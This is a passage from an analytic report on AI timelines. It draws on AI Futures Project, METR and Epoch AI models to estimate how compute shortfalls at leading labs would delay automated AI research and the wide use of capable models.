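In 38% of the December 2025 simulations run with the AI Futures Project's model, once AI had automated all research, each doubling of research speed came faster than the last purely because the AI systems got better at choosing and interpreting experiments. But with median settings, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, so continued acceleration would need more compute or other improvements.

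METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives another reason to expect small delays. In this model, capability depends on compute multiplied by software efficiency. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, so the product grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 15% loss of compute would cause a delay of about 0.8 months, if it didn't also slow the software work.

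Losing compute would probably slow research, though. METR assumes that compute has 65% to 88% of the weight in research output and labour the rest, whereas the OpenAI estimate behind the table above gives labour two thirds. Both sets of numbers are rough, and METR calls its own basically educated guesses. The disagreement matters a lot for a lab deciding whether to cut experiments, but less for METR's forecast, whose date for near-complete automation hardly changes with labour's share. In METR's model, automation multiplies labour and compute also grows quickly, so research speeds up under either weighting.

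Automated researchers also need chips to run on, and their experiments may need far more. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, the leading company uses about 6% of its compute to run a million copies of its best AI at 50 times human thinking speed, and sets aside 35% for their experiments. When labour is that plentiful, compute for experiments becomes the scarce input. For the same reason, improvements in coding automation matter less and less in the AI Futures model. A chip shortage at that stage would slow research more than it does now.

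Research speed may also have limits that neither more chips nor more AI workers can remove. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that even millions of virtual researchers could be held back by how much of their work can be done in parallel. If one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, a lab with fewer chips might be delayed less than its missing share of compute suggests.

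### The first system and its wide use

An AI timeline can mean the date when some lab first has a very capable system, or the date when people and businesses widely use such systems. The leading lab's compute matters most for when the first system arrives, while the world's compute matters more for when use becomes widespread.

Price rationing shortens the delay to the first date by lengthening the delay to the second. In the running example, if OpenAI and Anthropic take the chips they need from other buyers, they lose no time, while everyone else ends the year 2.4 months behind instead of 1.6. The other buyers include cloud companies that sell access to the two labs' models and firms that build products on open-weight models. They also include rival labs and Meta's advertising business, so 2.4 months is only a rough measure of the delay to wide use.

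A lab's internal choices can have the same effect. Suppose the two labs don't outbid anyone and end the year with 15% less compute than planned. If they had planned to use half their compute for inference, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025, and they make no cuts to research compute, inference compute falls 30% below plan. At fourfold annual growth, that puts inference compute 3.1 months behind plan. Cutting research and inference equally would put both 1.4 months behind.

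The effect on customers may be smaller than this, because better algorithms let labs serve a given model on fewer chips. But a new model might need far more compute per answer than the one it replaces. A lab could then announce it on schedule but offer it only to its highest-paying subscribers at first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

A delay in wide use can also slow the labs, because labs that sell less have less money to bid for chips the following year. METR points out that its own model and the AI Futures model leave out the wider economy's effects on AI progress. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, includes some of these effects by linking AI capabilities to the automation of work, economic output and further investment in chips.
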